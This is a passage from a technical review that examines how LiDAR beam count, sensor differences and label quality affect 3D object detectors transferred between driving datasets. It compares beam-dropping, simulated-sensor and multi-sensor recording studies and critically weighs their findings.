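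Sensor differences between datasets include beam count, horizontal resolution, field of view, rotation rate, the scale of the intensity values, and where the sensors sit on the vehicle. Sensor height affects the angle at which the laser hits cars and the road, and in Truck it creates a large blind spot in front of the vehicle, which a separate LiDAR has to cover. It also changes the road's vertical position in the detector's input. If coordinates start at the sensor, the ground is at about −1.8 metres in Rooftop and −3.4 metres in Truck, unless researchers shift the coordinates to match.

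Labels differ between datasets in rules and quality. Wang and colleagues note that Waymo puts all kinds of vehicles in one class, so a detector trained there reports trucks as cars, which count as false alarms on other datasets. Even the Ford F-Series, the best-selling vehicle in the United States at the time, is labelled a car in Argoverse and sometimes a truck in nuScenes. Class definitions also affect the measured sizes. Wang and colleagues found an average length of 4.64 metres for nuScenes cars, while Lu, Khatounabadi and Radha found 5.43 metres, probably because their car class includes larger vehicles.

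Rooftop lacks boxes for many distant objects, including a black car that is clearly visible in the camera image and received eight laser points. During training, a missing box trains the detector to treat a car with few laser points as background. During testing, it excludes a hard object from the score, and if a detector finds the object anyway, the detection counts as a false positive. Zenseact also lacks boxes for some objects that only the LiDAR captured, because its annotators worked from camera images.

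These gaps in the labels make the effect of beam count especially hard to separate from the effects of other dataset differences. Annotators more easily overlook objects with few laser points, so a sparse sensor can reduce a detector's accuracy through both the points and the labels. Two datasets with different sensors would then differ in their labels even if the same team had annotated both.

### How much of one loss could come from beams

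The transfer from nuScenes to Waymo looks like a natural test of beam count because Waymo's LiDAR is much denser. Lu, Khatounabadi and Radha tested this transfer with BEVFusion, a detector that combines LiDAR and cameras. They used looser IoU thresholds than usual, 0.5 for cars and 0.3 for pedestrians and cyclists. For cars, a model trained on Waymo scored 78.8, while the model trained on nuScenes scored 25.8, which is 53 points lower.

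They then prepared the data in four steps, without changing the beams, and retrained on nuScenes after each step. Shifting the coordinates so that the ground was at zero in both datasets raised the score for cars to 34.2. Removing the intensity values raised it to 44.0. Removing velocity prediction from the detector then raised it to 50.6, and finally giving both datasets the same classes raised it to 61.0.

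The four steps recovered 35 of the 53 lost points without adding or removing beams, so the sensor's 32 beams did not cause most of the original loss. The last step, which addressed the mismatch in class definitions, raised the pedestrian score from 17.9 to 55.5. The cyclist score rose only from 2.1 to 7.3, compared with 61.5 for a model trained on Waymo.

Beam count may account for some of the remaining eighteen-point loss for cars, but the two datasets still differ in cities, weather, car sizes, cameras, horizontal resolution and field of view. The steps may also interact, and the researchers added them in only one order, so the ten points credited to the class definitions might have been more or fewer if that step had come first. Because BEVFusion also uses images, some of the remaining loss may be unrelated to LiDAR.

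The experiment also helps explain why published scores for the same transfer vary so much. From nuScenes to Waymo, CenterPoint scored 0.9 over all classes, while PointRCNN scored 30.8 for cars at the same strict threshold in 2020. Malić and colleagues note that researchers commonly shift the height coordinates before testing, and some do more. A score labeled "untreated" in one paper can therefore involve preparation that another paper would present as a method.

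Despite these problems, papers still attribute performance drops measured this way to the sensor. *AutoExpert* (2025), for example, cites the different LiDARs to explain why CenterPoint trained on Argoverse 2 did very badly on nuScenes. This may be partly right, but the two datasets also come from different cities and follow different labelling rules, so the test does not isolate the effect of the LiDAR.

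If a developer moves a detector from a car like those in nuScenes to one like Waymo's without preparation, 53 points is a fair estimate of the drop in performance. A developer choosing between a 32-beam and a 64-beam sensor needs to know how much of that drop comes from the number of beams, which takes an experiment that changes only that number.

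## Beams removed from recorded scans, and simulated sensors

Researchers can imitate a sensor with fewer beams by deleting the points that some of the beams recorded in a real scan. The scene, the weather and the annotators' boxes stay the same, so if a detector does worse on the thinned scan than on the original, the missing points must be the cause.

Removing beams from a recorded scan requires knowing which laser produced each point, which many datasets don't store. Wei and colleagues calculate each point's inclination from its coordinates, θ = arctan(z / √(x² + y²)). Points from the same laser have similar inclinations, so for a 64-beam scan a clustering algorithm finds 64 central angles and assigns each point to the nearest. Deleting every second group leaves 32 beams, and repeating this leaves 16. A simpler method assumes the beams are evenly spaced, but it puts some points in the wrong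 group and leaves short broken lines in the scan.

Beam dropping also avoids the missing labels that come with sparse scans. The thinned copy keeps every box from the dense scan, so detectors at all densities have the same objects to find.

### Thinning a single dataset

Griesbacher and Fruhwirth-Reisinger thinned Zenseact's 128-beam scans to 64 and 32 beams. They trained PV-RCNN++, a later version of PV-RCNN, separately at each of the three beam counts and tested each trained detector at all three. The evaluation included vehicles up to 123 metres ahead. Each cell below gives AP at an IoU of 0.7, then at 0.4.

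| Trained on | Tested on 32 beams | Tested on 64 beams | Tested on 128 beams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 beams | 55.7 / 70.3 | 62.3 / 77.8 | 65.3 / 82.3 |
| 64 beams | 53.3 / 68.4 | 63.5 / 78.3 | 67.4 / 82.9 |
| 128 beams | 50.4 / 68.2 | 62.9 / 79.0 | 68.7 / 84.3 |

The largest domain gap is 9.4 percent, which occurs when the detector trained on 128-beam scans is tested on 32-beam scans at the stricter threshold. In the opposite direction, from 32 beams to 128, the gap is 5.1 percent. At an IoU threshold of 0.4, the gaps are 3.0 and 2.3 percent, respectively.

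Detection is still much worse with 32 beams than with 128, even though these domain gaps are small. At an IoU of 0.7, the detector trained on 128-beam scans falls from 68.7 to 50.4 when three quarters of the lines are removed, a loss of 18.3 points. A detector trained on 32-beam scans reaches 55.7 on the same reduced scans. The poorer scans therefore account for 13.0 points of the loss, and the mismatch between training and test data accounts for the other 5.3, which is the domain gap. The domain gap is the right number for a developer who already has a sparse sensor and is deciding whether to reuse a detector trained on dense data, but the total loss is more relevant to a developer choosing a sensor.

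### Thinning before a transfer between datasets

The same detector had much larger gaps between whole datasets, and their order was reversed. The gap was 67.4 percent from sparse to dense and 36.4 percent from dense to sparse. However, the sparse source was always Rooftop, so its missing labels and larger cars also affect the 67.4 percent figure.

Griesbacher and Fruhwirth-Reisinger therefore combined the two designs by training on each version of Zenseact and testing on Rooftop and Truck, which they left as recorded. The cities, cars and labels still differ between source and target, as they would in practice. Any change in the gap from one row of the table below to another comes from the beams in the training data.

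| Beams in the Zenseact training data | Gap on Rooftop (32 beams), IoU 0.7 | Gap on Rooftop, IoU 0.4 | Gap on Truck (128 beams), IoU 0.7 | Gap on Truck, IoU 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 38.4% | 13.1% | 41.5% | 28.0% |
| 64 | 41.2% | 11.1% | 37.2% | 23.7% |
| 128 | 45.8% | 9.2% | 32.5% | 20.5% |

On Truck, which has a dense sensor, denser training data helps at IoU thresholds of both 0.4 and 0.7. On Rooftop, moving from 32 to 128 training beams cuts the gap from 13.1 to 9.2 percent at 0.4 but widens it from 38.4 to 45.8 percent at 0.7.

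The detector trained on 128 beams finds more of Rooftop's cars than the one trained on 32 beams, but draws less accurate boxes around them. Its AP is 76.6 against 73.3 at the loose threshold, and 33.3 against 37.9 at the strict one. This is likely because closely spaced lines trace a car's edges, so a detector trained on them learns to place boxes using edges that a 32-beam scan often lacks. A detector trained on sparse scans learns to estimate the box from a few lines. The larger cars in Rooftop can't explain the difference, since both detectors were trained on the same Zenseact cars.

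Griesbacher and Fruhwirth-Reisinger recommend dense training data whatever the target sensor, because they consider missed objects more serious and harder to correct than badly fitted boxes. There is good evidence that box errors caused by car size are easy to correct. In *An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D Object Detectors*, Eskandar, Zhang and colleagues (2024) changed the size of the template boxes in a SECOND detector trained on Waymo. This raised its score on KITTI's cars from 16.4 to 66.8 without retraining, although they needed labelled KITTI data to choose the size. Neither study tested whether a similar correction works for boxes that fit badly because the scan has too few lines.

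The evidence for the recommendation on sparse targets is also limited. It comes from one detector and one pair of datasets, and the improvement on Rooftop is 3.3 points of AP. Elsewhere in the paper, the AP for the same transfer from 128-beam Zenseact to Rooftop is listed as 75.8 instead of 76.6, which would widen the gap from 9.2 to 10.1 percent. The steady trend from 32 to 64 to 128 beams suggests a real effect, but its size is uncertain. Rooftop and Truck are private, so other groups can't easily repeat the test.

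### More beams at test time

In the reverse experiment, the researchers kept the training data fixed and removed beams from the test data. At an IoU of 0.4, a detector trained on Rooftop scored 60.5 on Zenseact with 32 beams, 69.0 with 64 and 73.0 with 128. Its domain gap changed little, however, at 13.9, 11.8 and 13.4 percent.

The gap is the difference between this detector's score and that of a detector trained on Zenseact at the same density, which also improves as density increases, from 70.3 to 78.3 to 84.3. More lines on a car make it easier for any detector to find, so the detector trained on Rooftop benefits like the others without coping any better with the change of dataset. Malić and colleagues saw the same effect with a detector trained on nuScenes, whose precision on KITTI rose with the number of points they left in the scans.

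At an IoU of 0.7, the Rooftop detector scored 25.1, 26.7 and 22.4 on the same three versions. With 128 beams, it found the most cars but placed its boxes least accurately. Scans that are either sparser or denser than the training data seem to make box placement less accurate.

Griesbacher and Fruhwirth-Reisinger conclude that detectors tolerate moderate changes in beam count at test time. They write that doubling or halving the beams raises the gap at an IoU of 0.7 by 3 percent or less, but their results support this for only two of the four steps. The Rooftop detector's gap grows from 58.0 to 67.4 percent between 64 and 128 beams. A detector trained on Truck does only slightly worse with 64 beams than with 128, as its gap rises from 16.3 to 19.0 percent, but with 32 beams the gap reaches 28.6 percent. Its gap at the loose threshold roughly doubles between 64 and 32 beams, from 8.5 to 16.9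 percent.

### Do earlier studies favour sparse training data?

Griesbacher and Fruhwirth-Reisinger read three earlier studies as contradicting the recommendation to train on dense data, but the studies' results don't support that reading well. *Understanding the Domain Gap in LiDAR Object Detection Networks* (2022) concludes that a higher-resolution sensor at test time can improve detection whichever sensor supplied the training data, which is not an argument for training on sparse data. The other two are the study by Eskandar and colleagues and the simulated *LiDAR-CS Dataset*.

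Eskandar and colleagues thinned KITTI's 64-beam scans to 32 and 16 beams and compared nine detectors. Every detector trained on 16-beam scans scored higher on 64-beam scans than on the 16-beam scans it was trained for. Detectors trained on 64-beam scans scored much lower on 16-beam scans. PV-RCNN trained on 64 beams, for example, had a performance gap for cars of 5 percent on 32-beam scans and 26 percent on 16-beam scans. Its gap for pedestrians on 16-beam scans was 49 percent. The researchers conclude that moving from high to low resolution is much harder than the reverse.

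That comparison involves two different targets, but a developer normally has only one. On 64-beam scans, the detectors trained on 16 beams scored below those trained on 64, though usually not by much. On 16-beam scans, the detectors trained on 16 beams were clearly better. The results therefore support training on data that matches the target, and Eskandar and colleagues do not advise training on sparse data for a dense sensor.

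The loss may grow so quickly because removing lines leaves more of a voxel detector's cells empty. Taller cells are more likely to contain a line in both the dense and the sparse scan. Eskandar and colleagues trained three detectors with different cell heights, from 6.25 to 12.5 centimetres, and taller cells raised scores on 16-beam scans by 3 to 7 points, with little change on the original scans. The detectors trained on 64 beams also missed more objects on 16-beam scans than on 32-beam ones, so badly fitted boxes don't fully explain the losses.

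### Six simulated sensors in one scene

Jin Fang and colleagues, mostly at Baidu, built LiDAR-CS to give detectors scans of the same traffic from six sensors. Five are spinning LiDARs with 16, 32, 40, 64 and 128 beams. The sixth is a set of Livox units, which scan in a pattern without rings.

The simulator combines detailed scans of real streets with computer models of cars, trucks, pedestrians and riders. To imitate a sensor, it needs the direction of every laser pulse. Fang and colleagues get these directions from a few real scans by dividing each point's coordinates by its distance from the sensor, which leaves only its direction. They merge the directions from several scans, because some pulses in each scan produce no echo, and then remove duplicates.

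The simulator then projects the scene onto the six faces of a cube around the sensor and stores the distance to the nearest surface in each direction. For every pulse, it looks up this distance and places a point that far from the sensor. All six sensors sit 2 metres above the road, and the objects and labels are the same for each. Each sensor has 7,000 frames for training and 7,000 for testing.

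The table gives CenterPoint's mean average precision over five classes within 70 metres, with the domain gap in brackets, for three of the sensors.

| Trained on | Tested on 16 beams | Tested on 32 beams | Tested on 64 beams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 beams | 47.6 | 48.7 (14%) | 17.4 (78%) |
| 32 beams | 43.8 (8%) | 56.9 | 51.2 (34%) |
| 64 beams | 27.7 (42%) | 41.9 (26%) | 78.0 |

Fang and colleagues write that detectors trained at low resolution do comparably well at high resolution, but not the reverse. In their example, CenterPoint trained on a 32-beam sensor scores nearly as well on 64 beams (51.2) as on 32 (56.9), but CenterPoint trained on 64 beams scores 78.0 on 64 beams. Measured by the domain gap, CenterPoint loses more when trained on the sparser sensor than on the denser one in all three sensor pairs. The same is true of PointPillars, SECOND and PV-RCNN. PointRCNN shows the opposite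 in all three pairs, perhaps because it resamples every scene to a fixed number of points.

The LiDAR-CS results thus conflict with those from beam dropping, where moving from dense to sparse scans was harder, even though both designs hold the scene fixed. The conflict is clearest for detectors trained on 16 beams. In KITTI, they improved when given all 64 beams, but in LiDAR-CS, all five detectors did worse on 64.

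This is probably because the simulated sensors differ in more than the number of beams. A thinned scan is a subset of the original, so a detector trained on thinned scans and run on full ones receives all the familiar beams, plus new ones in between. In LiDAR-CS, the 64-beam sensor covers 26.9 degrees and the 32-beam sensor covers 40, so the 32-beam sensor's average spacing is about three times as wide, rather than the twice that halving the beams alone would give. The two sensors' beams also point in different directions.

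The 40-beam sensor supports this explanation. CenterPoint scored 77.2 when trained and tested on that sensor's scans, and 78.0 when trained and tested on the 64-beam sensor's. Swapping the two sensors' training data changed these scores by less than a point. If its beams were evenly spaced, the 40-beam sensor would put fewer than half as many lines on a distant car. Fang and colleagues attribute the near-identical results to the similar distribution of the two sensors' vertical angles.

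Both studies also removed lines from the training scans. When only the sensor differed, this raised scores nearly to those from training on the target sensor's own data. Fang and colleagues kept only the lines of the 64-beam scans closest to those of the target sensor. PV-RCNN's score rose from 39.9 to 52.3 on 32 beams and from 27.5 to 44.9 on 16 beams, compared with 53.5 and 46.3 when it was trained on data from the target sensor. Eskandar and colleagues randomly deleted lines from part of the KITTI training data, which raised PV-RCNN's score for cars on 16-beam scans from 54.1 to 71.6, compared with 72.7 when it was trained on 16-beam scans.

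Given these results, dense recordings are the better choice even for a sparse sensor, because a developer can thin them to match it, while missing lines are much harder to add. But thinning helped far less between real datasets. When PV-RCNN was trained on Waymo and tested on nuScenes, the same random deletion raised its car score only from 20.4 to 24.0, about a fifth of the way to the 37.9 it reached when trained on nuScenes.

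### Which detectors transfer best

Griesbacher and Fruhwirth-Reisinger chose PV-RCNN++ for their beam experiments after comparing six detectors on the transfers between their three datasets. These are the averages for vehicles.

| Detector | Works on | AP, IoU 0.7 | AP, IoU 0.4 | Gap, IoU 0.7 | Gap, IoU 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN++ | voxels and points | 37.2 | 71.2 | 42.8% | 16.2% |
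| IA-SSD | points | 34.7 | 66.1 | 41.5% | 18.3% |
| DSVT | pillars, transformer | 33.4 | 68.4 | 47.7% | 20.1% |
| SECOND | voxels | 30.6 | 70.4 | 47.6% | 16.0% |
| CenterPoint | voxels | 28.6 | 68.1 | 49.7% | 18.0% |
| PointPillars | pillars | 23.0 | 63.9 | 56.4% | 21.5% |

PV-RCNN++, which combines voxels and points, had the highest AP at both thresholds. SECOND found almost as many vehicles but fitted its boxes less accurately, while IA-SSD found fewer vehicles than SECOND but placed its boxes better. The choice of detector changed AP by 14 points at the strict threshold, similar to the 13 points lost on Zenseact by a detector trained for the missing beams.

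The two studies of real scans draw different conclusions about transformers, networks in which distant parts of a scene can influence each other directly. Eskandar and colleagues found that transformers transfer better than convolutional networks, which work through small neighbourhoods, as long as the detector also uses point features. Griesbacher and Fruhwirth-Reisinger dispute that transformers help, because the transformer detector DSVT did very well on the dataset it was trained on but only moderately on others. DSVT doesn't use point features, so its results don't contradict Eskandar and colleagues' finding.

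The narrower claim has a different weakness, because its best evidence depends on a single test. That evidence comes from VOTR-TSD, which resembles PV-RCNN but has a transformer in place of the convolutional network. VOTR-TSD averaged 41.3 for cars over six tests, against 38.9 for PV-RCNN. Its lead comes entirely from the transfer from nuScenes to KITTI, where it scored 26.3 and PV-RCNN scored 10.5. Over the other five tests, PV-RCNN averaged slightly higher, at 44.6 against 44.3.

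The transformers did worse still in the tests that changed only the beams. Eskandar and colleagues compared two pairs of detectors, one pair with point features and one without. The detectors in each pair differed mainly in whether they used a transformer or convolutions. Across three classes and two levels of thinning, the convolutional detector did better in eleven of the twelve comparisons. These tests therefore don't support choosing a transformer for its tolerance of missing beams. Detectors trained separately for each sensor may behave differently, since *RESOLVE* (Ding, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that transformers gained the least on average from a denser sensor.

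### What thinned and simulated scans leave out

Deleting every second beam from a recorded scan leaves the others in their original positions, but manufacturers do not design a 32-beam sensor by removing beams from one that has more. Many sensors concentrate their beams near the horizon, where distant cars appear. The 128-beam RoboSense Ruby Plus, for example, has 104 of its beams within about 10 degrees.

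In *A Lightweight Method for Validating Simulated LiDAR Configurations Based on Point Density* (2026), Degenstein, Spengler and colleagues measured how much this pattern matters. They recorded a car and a pedestrian moving away from a real Ruby Plus and repeated the scene in a simulator. For each metre of distance, they compared the number of points on the object in the recording and the simulation. Their similarity score is 1 minus the average relative error, so a perfect match scores 1.

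A simulated sensor with the right beam count and field of view but evenly spaced beams scored 0.27 for the car and 0.21 for the pedestrian. With the true beam angles, it scored 0.71 and 0.56. Each figure comes from a single run, and the simulated pedestrian had a different shape from the real one, but the improvement is large. LiDAR-CS avoids this error by taking its beam directions from real scans. *MR-LiDAR* (Cui, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that beam pattern matters for real sensors too, as an 80-beam and a 128-beam roadside unit with nearly identical downward beams gave comparable results.

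Beam dropping also leaves the spacing of points along each line unchanged. Zenseact's main LiDAR fires 3,270 times per beam in each turn, and Rooftop's fires 1,800 times, so the 32-beam version of Zenseact still has nearly twice as many points per line as the real 32-beam sensor it is supposed to resemble. For this reason, Wei and colleagues also thin the points along each line.

Cheaper sensors often have a shorter range. The sensor models in LiDAR-CS reach at most 100 metres with 16 beams, 120 with 64 and 245 with 128. When beams are removed from a 128-beam scan, the remaining beams keep the original's long range, so a test that counts cars out to 123 metres can overestimate how well a real sensor with fewer beams would perform. LiDAR-CS counts objects only up to 70 metres, where these limits matter less.

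Thinned scans keep the measurement errors of the expensive sensor that recorded them, while simulated scans are usually too clean. *A workflow for generating synthetic LiDAR datasets in simulation environments* (2025) lists range noise, missing returns, echoes that arrive by indirect paths and points that mix two surfaces as errors of real sensors, and warns that detectors trained on clean data can fail on scans that contain them. *LiDARsim* (2020) adds that simple simulators ignore how a surface's material and its angle to the laser affect the returns. Fang and colleagues fill in returns for pulses that produced no echo in the real scans, and they describe no later step that removes any returns. Their simulated sparse sensors may therefore return more points from dark or slanted surfaces than real ones would.

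Intensity is harder still to simulate. According to *NIDAR* (2026), simulators built on graphics engines omit it or approximate it roughly. Thinned scans keep the recorded values, but on the original sensor's scale. Omitting intensity could matter, since Lu, Khatounabadi and Radha gained ten points in transfer between nuScenes and Waymo just by removing it from the detector's input.

These omissions can bias the result in opposite directions. A thinned scan keeps the dense sensor's range, which can make its results look better than those from a real sparse sensor. But it may also lack the concentration of beams near the horizon that a real sparse sensor would have, which can make its results look worse.

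## Different LiDARs recording the same scene

The cleanest test of density is to mount several real LiDARs together and record the same traffic with all of them. Because the scene is the same, one set of annotated boxes can serve every sensor. The recordings also include each sensor's own beam layout, range and measurement errors, which thinned scans don't reproduce. Density still isn't the only difference, because LiDARs with different beam counts usually differ in field of view too, and two units can't be mounted in exactly the same place.

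Few recordings capture the same scene with different LiDARs. *Road Segmentation on low resolution Lidar point clouds for autonomous vehicles* (2020) states that lines were deleted from KITTI's 64-beam scans instead because no such recordings existed at the time.

### A 32-beam and a 64-beam sensor on one car

Richter, Faion and colleagues at Bosch recorded the same scenes with two kinds of LiDAR for *Understanding the Domain Gap in LiDAR Object Detection Networks*. They alternated 64-beam Hesai and 32-beam Velodyne units around the roof of one car and drove it 7,800 kilometres through 33 cities in six European countries, by day and night and in good and bad weather. From this drive they took about 13,100 frames with 432,000 labelled boxes. They trained a PIXOR-based detector on each kind of scan, starting from the same random weights, and tested both versions on both kinds of scan.

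Only the ratios between the four scores were published. If the lowest score is set to 100, the other three can be calculated to within about a point, because the ratios are rounded.

| Trained on | Tested on 32 beams | Tested on 64 beams |
|---|---|---|
| 32 beams | 106 | 117 |
| 64 beams | 100 | 125 |

Comparing results along a row gives what Richter and colleagues call the inference gap, the difference in AP from changing the test sensor for the same detector. AP was higher on 64-beam scans than on 32-beam scans for both detectors, by 25 percent for the one trained on 64 beams and 11 percent for the one trained on 32. Comparing results down a column gives the training gap, the difference from changing the training sensor. A detector trained on the sensor it was tested on scored higher than one trained on the other sensor, by 7 percent on 64-beam scans and 6 percent on 32-beam scans.

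A developer who replaces the 32-beam sensor with the 64-beam one therefore gains 11 percent without retraining and about 18 percent after retraining. The domain gap from training on one sensor and testing on the other is around 6 percent in either direction.

The detector trained on 64-beam scans needed 62 laser points on an object to find it half the time in 64-beam scans, but 98 in 32-beam scans. The one trained on 32-beam scans needed 70 points in 32-beam scans and 72 in 64-beam scans. So the denser sensor helped this second detector by putting more points on each object, not by letting it detect objects from fewer points.

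Results broken down by where objects were around the car support this. The benefit of testing on 64-beam scans was largest in directions where the 64-beam units outnumbered the others, while the training gap was about the same in every direction. This suggests two separate problems: a sparse scan contains less information, and an unfamiliar scan has a pattern the network hasn't learned. Early experiments with bad weather, in which fewer laser points return, showed a similar split.

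Richter and colleagues conclude that a developer who will use a sparse sensor should train on data from that sensor, even if denser data is available. Griesbacher and Fruhwirth-Reisinger recommend the opposite, but they base this on transfers to a different dataset, judged at a loose IoU threshold. When only the number of beams changed, their detectors also did best on 32-beam scans after training on 32 beams. Richter and colleagues' result is therefore the better guide for a developer who can record training data with the sensor the vehicle will carry. But it comes from a single detector design, and a difference of 6 or 7 percent is small enough that repeated training runs would be useful.

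### Three sensors at one intersection

RESOLVE, by Ding and colleagues, covers a wider range of densities. The team mounted LiDARs with 16, 64 and 128 beams on signal poles at two opposite corners of an urban intersection, one of each per corner, and added four cameras. The dataset has 26,000 point clouds and 220,000 boxes in ten classes, from pedestrians and golf carts to buses and trailers. Annotators drew the boxes on the merged scans of the two 128-beam units, and the team copied them to the other sensors. The sparse scans therefore have labels even for objects that an annotator would have missed in them.

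The 64-beam and 128-beam sensors have the same range and vertical field of view, and their mounting heights differ by only 17 centimetres. The 16-beam sensor has a narrower vertical field of view, from 15 degrees below the horizontal to 15 above, and the team mounted it lower so that it would cover nearly the same ground.

The table shows mAP under the nuScenes distance rule for nine of the ten detectors, each trained and tested on the same sensor.

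| Detector | Type | 16 beams | 64 beams | 128 beams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | convolutional | 68.2 | 76.6 | 78.0 |
| CenterPoint | convolutional | 79.9 | 86.4 | 87.4 |
| TransFusion-L | convolutional | 82.5 | 86.6 | 89.1 |
| VoxSeT | transformer | 87.4 | 89.1 | 90.1 |
| DSVT | transformer | 85.9 | 94.1 | 94.6 |
| Voxel Mamba | sequence model | 85.7 | 94.9 | 95.4 |
| LION | sequence model | 88.1 | 95.1 | 95.9 |
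| BEVFusion | LiDAR and cameras | 86.3 | 92.6 | 93.1 |
| UniTR | LiDAR and cameras | 89.7 | 94.4 | 94.9 |

Across all ten detectors, mean mAP rises by about 7.4 percent (roughly six points) from 16 to 64 beams and by about 1.0 percent (roughly one point) from 64 to 128. The step from 64 to 128 beams also makes the detectors 20 percent slower on average.

Some of the scores make little physical sense. VoxSeT's score for pedestrians falls from 97.1 with 16 beams to 85.7 with 64, and CenterPoint's score for cars drops from 85.9 to 79.3 and then rises to 90.2. Ding and colleagues say they did not tune every model fully, so differences of a few points may come from training. Still, every detector improved at least slightly with 128 beams, so a small real gain is likely. The gain might be larger on a harder test, since several detectors already score about 95 with 64 beams.

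The same caution applies to the finding that transformers gain least from a denser sensor. The transformer average covers only two models, VoxSeT, which gained 1.7 points from 16 to 64 beams, and DSVT, which gained 8.2. DSVT gained more than any of the three convolutional detectors in the table except SECOND. Two models with such different gains are weak evidence about transformers in general.

Extra beams improve detection most for small and distant objects. Going from 16 to 64 beams raises LION's score from 75.8 to 96.2 for motorcycles and from 90.2 to 96.3 for cars. For cars and larger vehicles, the number of beams matters little within 50 metres of the centre of the intersection but matters a lot beyond 70 metres.

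The detector's settings can matter more than the number of LiDAR beams. The SECOND scores in the table come from a grid with 30-centimetre cells. With 10-centimetre cells, SECOND scored 82.0 on 16-beam scans, higher than its 78.0 on 128-beam scans with the coarser grid. The finer grid used nearly six times as much memory and made the detector 39 percent slower. A developer with a sparse sensor may therefore improve detection more by adding computing power than by adding beams.

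### Tracks and camera images

Ding and colleagues fed BEVFusion's boxes to five trackers. The average position error of the tracks fell by 5.1 percent from 16 to 64 beams and by another 14.1 percent from 64 to 128, even though detection had nearly levelled off. The main tracking metric changed less consistently as beams were added. With CenterPoint's tracker, the motorcycle score rose from 76.9 to 82.1 to 92.0, but with AB3DMOT, an older tracker, the truck score fell from 48.7 to 42.4 to 39.4.

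In the team's example scenes, the 16-beam sensor produced broken tracks for pedestrians and golf carts, and the track of a fast truck started late. Both errors shorten the history a forecaster would receive.

The choice of detector changed the tracks far more than the sensor did. Replacing BEVFusion with Voxel Mamba reduced position errors by 69 to 85 percent with 16 beams and by 38 to 71 percent with 128. Yet on 16-beam scans the two detectors have almost the same mAP, at 86.3 and 85.7. This is probably because the distance rule, at its loosest setting, accepts boxes up to 4 metres from the true centre, so a box 10 centimetres off scores almost the same as one 40 centimetres off. mAP under this rule therefore poorly predicts how accurately a tracker will place an object.

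With Voxel Mamba's boxes, the 64-beam and 128-beam sensors give almost identical tracking scores. With CenterPoint's tracker, nine of the ten classes have the same score and the tenth differs by 0.1. Two sensors would not normally match this closely, particularly when the underlying detection scores differ by a point or more in some classes. This part of the comparison may contain an error, so it is weak evidence that tracking stops improving at 64 beams.

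Adding cameras helped about as much as switching to the LiDAR with the next-higher beam count. TransFusion-L and BEVFusion share the same kind of LiDAR network, but only BEVFusion also uses camera images. BEVFusion scored 86.3 with 16 beams, nearly the same as TransFusion-L's 86.6 with 64 beams. BEVFusion scored 92.6 with 64 beams, above TransFusion-L's 89.1 with 128 beams.

However, cameras helped most with 64 beams, adding 6.0 points, and least with 16, adding 3.8. With 128 beams they added 4.0. LION, which uses LiDAR alone, beat BEVFusion at all three densities. The benefit of cameras was clearer at long range. Beyond 70 metres, accuracy fell by 37 percent for the model without images and by 20 percent for the model with them.

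Much of BEVFusion's advantage seems to depend on training its camera and LiDAR parts together. Training the LiDAR part without feedback from the combined task lowered the score from 93.1 to 89.4, close to TransFusion-L's 89.1. These results come from four fixed cameras that watched the same intersection throughout. A detector can learn such a background well, which would make the images more useful than those from a moving car.

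### Training on one sensor and running on another

The losses are much larger when the training and test sensors differ. Ding and colleagues found that Voxel Mamba trained on 128-beam scans lost 4.6 percent on the 64-beam sensor and about 40 percent on the 16-beam one. When trained on 16-beam scans, it lost about 40 percent on denser scans.

If these drops are relative to the detector's score on its own sensor, the 128-beam version scored about 57 on 16-beam scans, down from 95.4. A version trained on 16-beam scans scored 85.7, so roughly 10 of the 38 lost points came from the poorer sensor and 28 came from training on a different sensor. Griesbacher and Fruhwirth-Reisinger found the reverse when they thinned 128-beam scans to 32 beams, where the missing information lowered performance more than the mismatch between training and test scans did.

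Detectors that also used images had the same problem. BEVFusion lost much of its accuracy when the LiDAR changed, though it remained usable. UniTR's mAP fell almost to zero in some combinations of training and test LiDARs, in both directions. UniTR processes LiDAR and image data in one transformer, and Ding and colleagues think that it relies on the LiDAR data to locate objects in the images, so it can no longer do this reliably when the LiDAR pattern changes. UniTR was also the best detector on 16-beam scans when it had trained on them, so a high score on a detector's own sensor doesn't mean it will work well on another.

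### Thinned scans and the real 16-beam sensor

RESOLVE contains real sparse scans as well as dense ones, so it can also be used to test beam dropping. Ding and colleagues dropped beams from their 128-beam scans to leave 64 and 16, and from their 64-beam scans to leave 16. They then compared detection on these reduced scans with detection on scans from the real sensors. The table gives AP on a scale from 0 to 1.

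| Scans | Pedestrians, 0–50 m | Pedestrians, 50–70 m | Bicycles, 0–50 m | Bicycles, 50–70 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real 16-beam | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| 128 thinned to 16 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| 64 thinned to 16 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

The thinned scans greatly underestimate how well a real 16-beam sensor performs. At 64 beams they overestimate performance, giving a higher mAP than the real sensor within 70 metres. Ding and colleagues conclude that thinning is unsuitable for simulating a real low-resolution sensor.

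The description of the experiment doesn't specify which scans each detector was trained on, and what the results show depends on this. The scores for the real 16-beam scans match those of detectors trained on that same sensor. If the detectors tested on thinned scans were also trained on thinned scans, their low scores would mean that thinning destroys information that a real sparse sensor keeps. But if they were trained on real scans, the test also includes a change of sensor. Such changes lowered Voxel Mamba's scores by about 40 percent in the same dataset, enough to account for most of the losses in the table.

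The way the scans were thinned could also explain part of the difference. The dense sensors cover a wider vertical angle than the 16-beam one, so keeping every eighth line spreads 16 beams over that wider angle and puts fewer on each pedestrian. Wei and colleagues introduced their field-of-view correction to avoid this mistake, and it would have kept more than 16 lines here. Ding and colleagues instead attribute the differences to the vertical spacing of the beams, the optics, and the way real sensors lose returns.

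The real sensor's AP of 0.95 is surprisingly high and hard to explain from a single scan. Its beams are 2 degrees apart, which is 2.1 metres at a distance of 60 metres, so on average fewer than one scan line hits a pedestrian there. RESOLVE measures distance from the centre of the intersection, so one of the two 16-beam units may have been much closer to the pedestrians. The dataset also treats a box as valid only if it contains more than about five points from the sensor being tested. If the scoring used only valid boxes, it would have left out the pedestrians that the sparse sensor barely hit.

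The safest conclusion is that a score on thinned scans poorly predicts the score on scans from a real sensor. This experiment doesn't refute comparisons among thinned scans, such as whether a detector trained on 32 lines copes with 64, because they don't depend on that prediction.

### Beams that reach the target

A sensor's beam count includes beams that never hit a road user. Cui and colleagues therefore define the effective beam count as the number of beams whose measured angles fall between the top and the bottom of the target. On flat ground, for a sensor at height H and an object of height h at distance d, these limits are

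θ_top = −arctan((H − h) / d),  θ_bottom = −arctan(H / d)

This gives about the same number as the formula for laser lines on a car if the beams are evenly spaced, but uneven spacing can make the result very different.

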